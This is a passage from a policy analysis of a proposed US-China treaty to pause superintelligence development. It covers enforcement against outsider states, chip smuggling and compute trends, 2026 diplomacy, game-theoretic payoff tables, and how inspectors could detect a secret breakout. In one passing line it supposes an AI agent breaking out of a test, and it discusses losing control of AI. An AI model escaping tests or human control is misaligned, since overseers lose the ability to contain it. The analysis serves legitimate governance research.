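- restrict its trade, freeze its assets and refuse visas to its people;
- appeal to the UN Security Council;
- attack the project itself, by hacking or with military force.

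Members could use force only in an emergency or after everything else had failed. They would have to explain publicly why they used it, limit the harm to others and end the attack once the project had stopped. The Executive Council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. No member would have to attack anyone, but all would have to assist reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not impede them.

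A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the landmine treaty. The other members could spend that year making sure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The departing country would have to cooperate, but a government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse.

### Can members hold outsiders back?

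The compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, because developers keep finding better methods. Suppose training a dangerous model would take 100,000 H100s today. The table shows how many it would take in later years if the threefold annual fall continued, and how many if limits on research slowed it to 1.5-fold.

| Years from now | Chips needed if methods improve threefold a year | Chips needed if they improve 1.5-fold a year |
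|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 140 | 8,800 |
| 8 | 15 | 3,900 |

The model would fit on an unmonitored cluster within eight years on the faster path, and after more than 21 years on the slower one. If a halt has to last for decades, limits on research are therefore as important as limits on chips, but they are much harder to extend to people outside the agreement.

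Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Someone outside the agreement could make a similar discovery with little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry about an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than present methods, because the whole agreement would be weak against it.

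A government outside the agreement could build on work that is already public. Thousands of published papers explain how to build a large language model, and it could download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and use its own chips to improve it. No treaty can recall these papers or models, but stopping future releases would at least keep outsiders' starting point from improving. This is one more reason to include China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models.

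Many chips also get past current export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute and slightly more than xAI was using. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. These figures cover only hardware that entered China. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, which Epoch notes is generally legal.

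Controls could be tighter than this. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has held off on harsher measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia, and that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing has avoided to build up its own industry. An agreement that included China would also give the largest buyer of smuggled chips a reason to help stop the trade. Still, even a little smuggling might be enough. If an outsider got one chip for every hundred that smugglers brought into China, it would have 6,600. In the example above, that would be enough after about two and a half years on the faster path and nearly seven on the slower one.

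China's own chip industry is far behind. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

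These percentages are good evidence that China would struggle to win a race, but much weaker evidence that America could stop it from reaching a particular level of capability while American companies stood still. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and Nvidia supplies 60% of the growth, 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 would be about 900,000 H100 equivalents, 50% more than xAI was using at the end of 2025.

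Chip controls can help keep America ahead of China while both countries advance, but they can't replace China's participation in a long pause, because China already has about two million H100 equivalents, skilled developers and a growing industry of its own. Denying chips to a country that starts with few and cannot make them should work for several years, and for longer if treaty members can also slow the improvement of AI methods.

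### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A government could abuse the powers that would make the agreement enforceable. Officials would know where every large group of AI chips was, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. Two governments would have the final say over what kinds of AI anyone could build.

Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think the alternative is worse. If the race continues and somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people at a private company might control it, with hardly any public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, shared control and openness about how officials use those powers would reduce the risk of abuse. This reply should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who think it is decades away would have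 to accept surveillance now to protect against something they don't expect for decades.

The other objection is that enforcement could start a war. MIRI responds that a government that believed a rival's project might kill everyone could attack it with or without a treaty. Under a treaty, that government could first try other measures, such as inspections and sanctions, and everyone would know what would provoke an attack. But the council would judge an attack only afterwards, so a member could act on its own reading of the evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A data centre is easier to misjudge than a missile site, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train the next model.

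The threat of force would also be less believable against countries with nuclear weapons. Seven countries besides the United States and China have them, and no government would lightly bomb a data centre in Russia, India or France. Members would have to persuade these countries to join or keep them short of chips. France and India are the ones to approach early, because France already has its own AI developer, India has plenty of engineers, and both could buy chips freely until an agreement began.

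## Would the United States and China agree?

An agreement meant to outlast the American lead in AI needs both the United States and China. By early December 2026, neither government had offered to limit how fast its companies develop AI, but the two had begun to discuss its dangers. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

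### What Washington has said and done

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the companies' concerns "a hoax", said that robots would not take over the world, and explained why he would press on: "Whoever wins AI, wins." David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hinder newer rivals. He added that if the companies were frightened by their unreleased models, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Such unilateral restraint gains the world about two months in Gan's model of three companies.

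After a summit with Xi in Washington later that month, Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his estimate that America leads by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", roughly twice the lead that Epoch AI's figures suggest.

Trump's tone had softened by November. On the 20th, back from another meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, and a growing number of technology outages had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Incidents may be changing his mind after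 essays failed to. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same week that America "must stay ahead", because the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

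On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which had been a largely legal way around the controls. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

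### What Beijing has said and done

Alberto writes that Xi called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", but NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* attributes the phrase to an editorial in the state-run Global Times. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes a similar phrase to the government as a whole. A newspaper editorial does not commit Xi to refusing a treaty. The editorial also attacked the plan's terms more than the idea of slowing down. It objected to the chip controls and to excluding China from AI governance, which it said would make a loss of control more likely.

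In September, Xi spoke about cooperation on AI. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, he called for open-source AI and mentioned a proposal for a global pact on AI governance, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". He did not say how. More open-source releases would make a slowdown harder to maintain.

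China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November chip rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has leverage of its own, since it suspended some export restrictions on critical minerals under a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027.

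### What the talks have produced

The two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. One argument for the talks, from former American officials, is that the United States would learn about China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A government can therefore want talks without wanting to slow AI development.

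In September the presidents set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune reported. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

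The most specific result came from Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, the presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have yet to explain which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two countries took two years to reach a verbal agreement extending that principle to other military decisions.

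Nothing the United States and China have agreed to so far would delay the development of a more capable model. Bessent made a similar point about the military understanding, which he described as having nothing to do with competition.

### When racing is the best choice, and when it isn't

Whether the two governments could agree on a real limit depends largely on how dangerous they think a race is, and on how much they think they would gain by winning. Suppose each can either race to superintelligence or hold back. Each scores the outcomes from 0, a catastrophe that ruins both countries, to 100, sole control of a working superintelligence. If the rival gets sole control, that is worth 20. If both hold back, each gets 70. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. (The numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.)

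Suppose both governments think that a country developing superintelligence alone has a 5% chance of losing control of it, and that a race raises this to 10%. The American score comes first in the table.

| Small danger | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 70, 70 | 19, 95 |
| America races | 95, 19 | 54, 54 |

America does better by racing whether China holds back (95 against 70) or races (54 against 19). China is in the same position, so both race and get 54, although both would prefer the 70 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back means little unless the penalty for cheating is more than 25.

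Now suppose both governments put the chance of losing control at 40% for a country working alone and 60% in a race.

| Large danger | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 70, 70 | 12, 60 |
| America races | 60, 12 | 24, 24 |

If China holds back, America now prefers to hold back too, because racing alone would bring it only 60. Neither country wants to cheat on an agreement that the other is keeping. But if China races, America still gets more by racing (24) than by holding back (12). A government that distrusts its rival may therefore race even though it would much prefer that both hold back.

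The change comes from two beliefs. Let W be the value of winning, M the value of mutual restraint, and s the chance that a country working alone loses control. A government would rather keep an agreement that its rival is keeping if

s > 1 − M / W.

With the numbers above, the chance must be more than 30%. If winning were worth 200, the chance would have to be more than 65%, and if winning were worth only 80, 12.5% would be enough. A president who expects to win trillions of dollars and lasting military superiority therefore needs far more persuading about the danger than one who expects a few profitable years for his country's software companies.

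The formula does not include how bad losing would be, but that determines how much the two countries must trust each other. In the large-danger case, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 55% chance that China will too. If it thought a Chinese victory was as bad as a catastrophe, it would need to be 67% sure that China would hold back. If it thought life under a Chinese superintelligence would be half as good as winning, it would lose nothing by holding back even if it was sure that China would race.

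A race can start if just one of the two governments doubts the danger. If the United States believes the small-danger numbers and China believes the large-danger ones, the United States races, and China does too because it expects the United States to. In September, Trump said that machines would not take over and that the winner would win everything, which corresponds to a small s and a large W. In November, he worried that the technology may be "too super", which suggests a larger s, though he repeated that whoever wins it wins.

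Less is known about what Xi believes. Some prominent Chinese scientists take the danger seriously, including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He has said that AI threatens human existence more than nuclear or biological weapons do, according to a 2025 South China Morning Post article that urged the two presidents to sign a treaty. But Yao does not decide policy, and Xi's public remarks about human control are too general to show how likely he thinks a disaster is.

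### Does uncertainty favour racing?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments have a reason to race because nobody knows the chance of losing control of AI or of a rival cheating. It applies a rule called minimax regret, under which a government works out how much worse off each choice could leave it than the best choice would have, then picks the one whose largest possible loss is smallest. If it pauses, a rival could secretly carry on, succeed, and dominate it for good, while the worst case if it cheats is that others catch it and impose sanctions or bomb its data centres. The essay assumes that the first loss is larger, and concludes that a government that can't rule out secret cheating should cheat.

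The conclusion depends on leaving out the possibility that a government that cheats loses control of its own AI. With the scores above, a government that pauses and loses a race it could have won gets 20 instead of 100, a regret of 80. A government that races when its rival would have paused, and then loses control, gets 0 instead of 70, a regret of 70. The rule still recommends racing, but only narrowly. If living under the rival's superintelligence were worth 40 rather than 20, the worst regret from pausing would fall to 60 and the rule would recommend a pause. The argument therefore rests on the judgement that subordination to a rival is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Many people in Washington and Beijing may well believe this, but uncertainty alone does not establish it.

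A commenter similarly objected that the AIs might be the only winners, in which case the cheat would lose along with everybody else. The essay's author accepted that this turns the prize into a lottery but thought there was still a case for racing, because a rival's safety research could look exactly like an attempt to cheat. In a footnote, the author also conceded that the result is open to dispute if the punishment for cheating is nuclear war.

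Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, so a government that follows it would make the same choice whether its rival had a 1% or a 60% chance of getting away with cheating. The essay defends this by arguing that nobody can know the chance, but a government does not need an exact figure to act sensibly. In the large-danger case, it only needs to think that its rival is more likely than not to comply. Inspections could give it grounds for thinking so if they would catch a breach in time.

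The essay's stronger reason for calling the Cold War a poor guide is that the contest over AI may happen only once. Rivals often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again and don't want to lose later cooperation for a gain today. If the first superintelligence ended the contest for good, the other side would have no later chance to punish the cheat. This is a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma, but it matters much less if both sides think the danger is large, because each then prefers to hold back even in a contest played only once.

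### The argument that racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China could not safely let America build it first, and might attack to prevent that. The winner might also lose control of an AI built in a hurry or, if it kept control, use the AI to escape democratic checks at home. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, as in the large-danger table, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

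The threat of war can make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, even if losing control is unlikely. With the small-danger numbers, this happens once the chance that any attempt to build superintelligence also starts a war as bad as a catastrophe exceeds about 26%.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add, in *Against racing to AGI*, that proponents of racing overrate the prize. A country that finished first might not be able to dominate the others completely, for example because they would still have nuclear weapons. If winning were worth 73 rather than 100, racing alone would be slightly worse than mutual restraint in the small-danger case. Combining smaller versions of both corrections, such as a prize worth 85 and a 14% chance of war, would have the same effect.

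These arguments give America and China good reasons to prefer a treaty that both keep, but weaker reasons to hold back while the other races. In the large-danger case, a country working alone has a 40% chance of losing control. If China has already started racing in that case, America should stay out only if its entry would push the combined risk above 80%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is in nobody's interest because a government can instead seek cooperation or deter its rival. That is true only if the rival responds to the offer or the threat.

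A government also has to believe the arguments to act on them. Bessent appears to believe the opposite, that staying ahead protects America from dangerous AI.

### Does the country that is behind have more reason to agree?

The scores so far assume that the two countries are equally likely to win a race. Suppose instead that America has an 80% chance of winning, and that the race carries a 10% chance of losing control. America's expected score from racing would then be 76, and China's would be 32. A mutual pause is worth 70 to each, so China would gain a great deal from it, but America would be worse off, even if it were certain that China would comply. America would prefer the pause only if it thought the chance of losing control in a race was more than about 17%.

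Trump reasons in this way when he says that other countries want to stop America's progress because it is ahead. This reasoning is also a problem for people who want America to extend its lead before slowing down. Qian heard that view from several people in Washington, who said that stricter export controls would make the country more comfortable with pacing. A longer lead lets America slow down alone for longer, but it also makes America more likely to win, so America must see more danger before it prefers a treaty. If its chance of winning rises to 90%, the danger at which it prefers a treaty rises from 17% to 24%. If the two countries were tied, America would prefer a treaty at any level of danger.

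Qian doubts that any lead would feel long enough for the leader to stop. Americans who worry about China point to its engineers, its data and its electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States. Qian replies that power is of little use without advanced chips, and that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If such worries persist regardless of benchmark results, the leading country can still fear losing and refuse to stop.

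A pause is worth 70 to China only if it leaves China free to catch up later. A pause that locked in American superiority, with the chip controls still in force, might be worth little more to China than losing the race, and the Global Times complained about roughly these terms. China may also expect its chances to improve as its own chip industry grows, in which case it would welcome a pause now but have less reason to keep to it in ten years. In 2026 it has welcomed the dialogue with Washington and asked for open technology but hasn't offered to stop anything itself, which fits a government that is interested in talks but wants better terms.

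### Amodei's four levels

Amodei has become more hopeful about China. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going and he could not see how to convince them to stop. By September he was proposing to try to convince them, with four possible agreements ordered from easiest to hardest. The Associated Press describes the first three.

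The easiest agreement to reach is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Each country would give up almost nothing, since both have already renounced such weapons and neither wants terrorists to have them. The two presidents needed only one meeting to reach a similar agreement, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. A similar written ban looks attainable within a year or so. It would not slow the development of more capable AI, though it could reduce the harm that existing models do.

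It would be harder to agree on testing models before release for dangers such as hacking, possibly through a global standards body. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is a step towards this, and the leading American companies already accept outside evaluation under the White House Accord. But nobody has proposed in the official talks that a failed test should block a release. Tests before release would also miss the models that companies use only in-house. Anthropic finished Mythos about four months before the public could use it, and a company racing to automate its own research might never release its most dangerous model.

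The next level is a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast progress to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is fair on incentives. A limit that applied equally to both countries could leave America in front, so Washington would lose less from it than from a pause. But each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and compliance with a speed limit on research inside a data centre is much harder to observe. Neither government has yet shown any sign of wanting a limit, either. Trump has ruled out slowing AI development, Xi's published remarks don't mention a limit, and Congress has not passed even the domestic waiting period that Amodei wants.

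A full pause is furthest from what either government has said it wants, and Amodei opposes one. It has some support in Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. To agree to a pause and keep it without heavy penalties, both governments would have to believe something close to the large-danger numbers, and Trump, at least, has shown little sign of that.

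The easier agreements might make the harder ones more likely. Officials who had spent a year comparing tests would have a better idea of what a speed limit should measure, and a working incident channel could show each side that the other reports its accidents honestly. The easier agreements might equally make the harder ones less likely, by letting both presidents claim they had dealt with the problem. The incident channel will provide some early evidence, since either government could use it the next time an AI agent breaks out of a test.

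### What American voters want

American voters are more worried than their president. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

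These polls show that a president could slow AI down without defying public opinion. They are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because neither question covered what America should do if China didn't slow down, or how much people would give up for a slowdown. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want America to develop advanced AI before China does.

Voters have had some influence through elections. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, after a campaign in which voters from both parties opposed the unchecked spread of data centres. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an economist who thinks the result leaves Trump less able to deliver what he promises Xi. A formal treaty would also require two thirds of the Senate, and so many Republican votes as well as Democratic ones. Trump could sign a less formal agreement on his own authority, but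 his successor could abandon it just as easily.

### How fast diplomacy moves

Talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of how long a wider treaty could take. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

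Two governments can move faster than the United Nations. America and China went from agreeing to talk in May to a standing dialogue in September and a spoken understanding in November. But they are slower to put agreements in writing. China revealed in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing accidents and handling crises, and officials were still working on it in early December, partly because the American administration was divided. That memorandum covers an old subject and would not require either side to give up a weapon. A limit on the speed of AI development would be a new kind of agreement, about a technology both governments consider vital, and at the pace the AI Futures Project expects, the takeoff period could last only 18 months.

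## Could a secret breach be caught in time?

If the United States and China both sign a pause and only one obeys it, the obedient country is pausing alone without knowing it. The governments most worried about AI are also the least likely to cheat, so a treaty that nobody can check, like a request for volunteers, mainly slows the most safety-minded. The Biological Weapons Convention was 17 years old when the first major defector from the secret Soviet programme reached the West. A breach of an AI pause would have to be caught much sooner, because in Gan's main case a follower that carried on in secret would catch up with a halted leader in 12 months.

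A breakout is a secret advance by a party that has agreed to pause. The response window is the time the other parties have to detect a breakout and respond before it decides the race. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that discovery comes too late if the cheat has already finished the forbidden training run and copied the model.

### What inspectors would check

Most plans for verifying a pause start with chips. As the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, building frontier AI requires a great deal of computing power, and governments can track the hardware or change its design.

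Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

- Did each declared model come from the training its developer reported?
- Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
- Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

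They consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which lets inspectors ignore smaller projects. They describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle confirm compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to evade all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its own work | Unsolved technical problems, and a country may not trust the chip's maker |
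| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did, for comparison with the declared amount | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report a breach safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
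| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Hard to prove a breach to third parties |

The sensors would help inspectors account for a data centre's computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would repeat a sample of that work on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the unaccounted-for chip-hours, and the data centre would pass if there were too few for a forbidden training run.

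Scher and Thiergart also like a cruder method that does not require inspectors to see any code. The chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger flow of data that many groups exchange when they train a model together.

Finding hidden chips would mean tracking chips from the factory, since few companies make them and a secret data centre may be hard to spot.

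Even perfect verification can show only that a country followed the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that someone must still work out whether a limit on training prevents dangerous models.

### How much of this exists

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and putting up cameras as soon as governments let them in. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology either. The Soviet case is a reason not to rely too heavily on whistleblowers and interviews, because tens of thousands of people worked on that programme and a secret AI project might need far fewer.

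The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development. Their most promising exception is a secure processor that would attach to existing chips. They thought designing and testing it could take under two years.

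That was in November 2024. In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's treaty proposal, estimated that the necessary monitoring technology was one to two years away, so the expected wait had hardly shortened in 20 months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are now building components and pilot systems, though Amodo works in the field and has an interest in its success. A treaty signed in early 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and informants at first.

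Money is a smaller obstacle. According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, under an eighth of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

### How much monitoring is enough?

A treaty can deter cheating without a high chance of catching it. Gan shows this with a game in which two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose to pause or advance AI development. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

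| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race openly | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Now suppose a country breaks out and its rival finds out within the response window. The rival restarts its own programme, because an open race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. If q is the chance of discovery in time, a cheat expects

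1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q),

which is no more than the 2.5 from complying as long as q is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%.

So a chance of discovery of about one in three is enough to deter a breach, but a government that breaks out anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government might break out because it misjudged the odds or because it valued control more than its rival realised. If control were worth 8 to each country rather than 4, the chance of discovery would have to be 50% to deter a breach.

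Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan measures it by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a breakout was under way. With a response window of w months, the chance of discovery in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so w is 12. A 32% chance of catching a breach in time then requires a monthly detection rate, m, of 0.032, which means that discovery would take 31 months on average. Monitoring at that rate lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, or 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is still better than a race.

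Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. This limits m to 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, which would catch a breakout within 12 months only 49% of the time. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10% would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the treaty. In this game, the countries would accept enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still have at least a 51% chance of success.

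Both countries may race even when the monitoring is adequate. A country that is sure its rival will cheat does better by cheating too, so the treaty works only if each expects the other to comply.

### Why time runs out

Companies keep buying chips during a pause. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's takeoff model, a secret programme started two years into the pause would do its own research four times as fast as one started on the first day. The follower would still be just as far behind in capability, but it could close the gap in 5.74 months instead of 12.

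| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32%, which costs each country more. The window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause, and from then on deterrence costs more than the treaty is worth. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but each country would rather race than pay for the inspections.

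A detection standard that works at first can therefore fail later. For example, a treaty might require inspectors to detect any breach within a year. If the follower breaches the treaty in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up more than a month before they detected the breach. Gan suggests that a long treaty could tighten its standard over time or schedule an earlier restart.

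### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs. Each row of the table changes one part of the main case.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
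| Follower gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Follower gets none of its progress from diffusion | Never starts |
| Countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

(With monitoring at half the cost, the treaty in effect lasts the full 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a breakout could succeed.)

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. Gan finds that the benefit remains as long as checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

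The rows on diffusion matter most for the United States and China, because China's compute figures are closer to the case that ends in month 8.0 than to the main case. Unless Chinese chip-hours are much less productive than American ones, the main case overstates how long a treaty would last.

Governments may also respond more slowly than Gan assumes in the main case, where the leader restarts as soon as it learns of a breakout. If restarting took more than about five months, cooperation would not hold even on the first day. Washington's slow exit from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty suggests a restart could be slow, though an AI company with its chips still running could resume training much faster than an army could build missiles.

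The payoffs are also illustrative, and greater danger can make the treaty either easier or harder to sustain. If one country advancing alone carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe, instead of the assumed 20%, neither would want to cheat while the other complied, and monitoring would be unnecessary. But if only the danger of an open race rose, past about 53%, a country that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than race, so the cheat would have no response to fear. When Gan uses the 80% risk of a full-speed race from his takeoff model, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout until safety research has made a race less deadly, so cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With his lower estimate of the danger, a race carries a 28% risk, and the treaty is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

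Gan may make the treaty look more fragile than it is by treating the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. In his own takeoff model, a leader that waited 36 months would still finish first, so the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered. His assumption is more realistic if a country could use a temporary lead straight away, for example to hack its rival's military.

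Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In practice, ambiguous evidence could lead a government to restart when nobody had cheated, and a shorter window makes this more likely because it leaves less time to check.

### What else inspectors would learn

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat those as negligible and look at what inspectors learn. A treaty has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. Where no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though a treaty would leave both better off.

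Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. The most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only large warships, which countries could count through espionage without sending inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

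*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the conflict is more severe for some technologies than others. Daley places AI between missiles and biological weapons. A large data centre is as easy to see as a missile silo, but its chips may serve both shoppers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Inspectors checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how its best company trains models.

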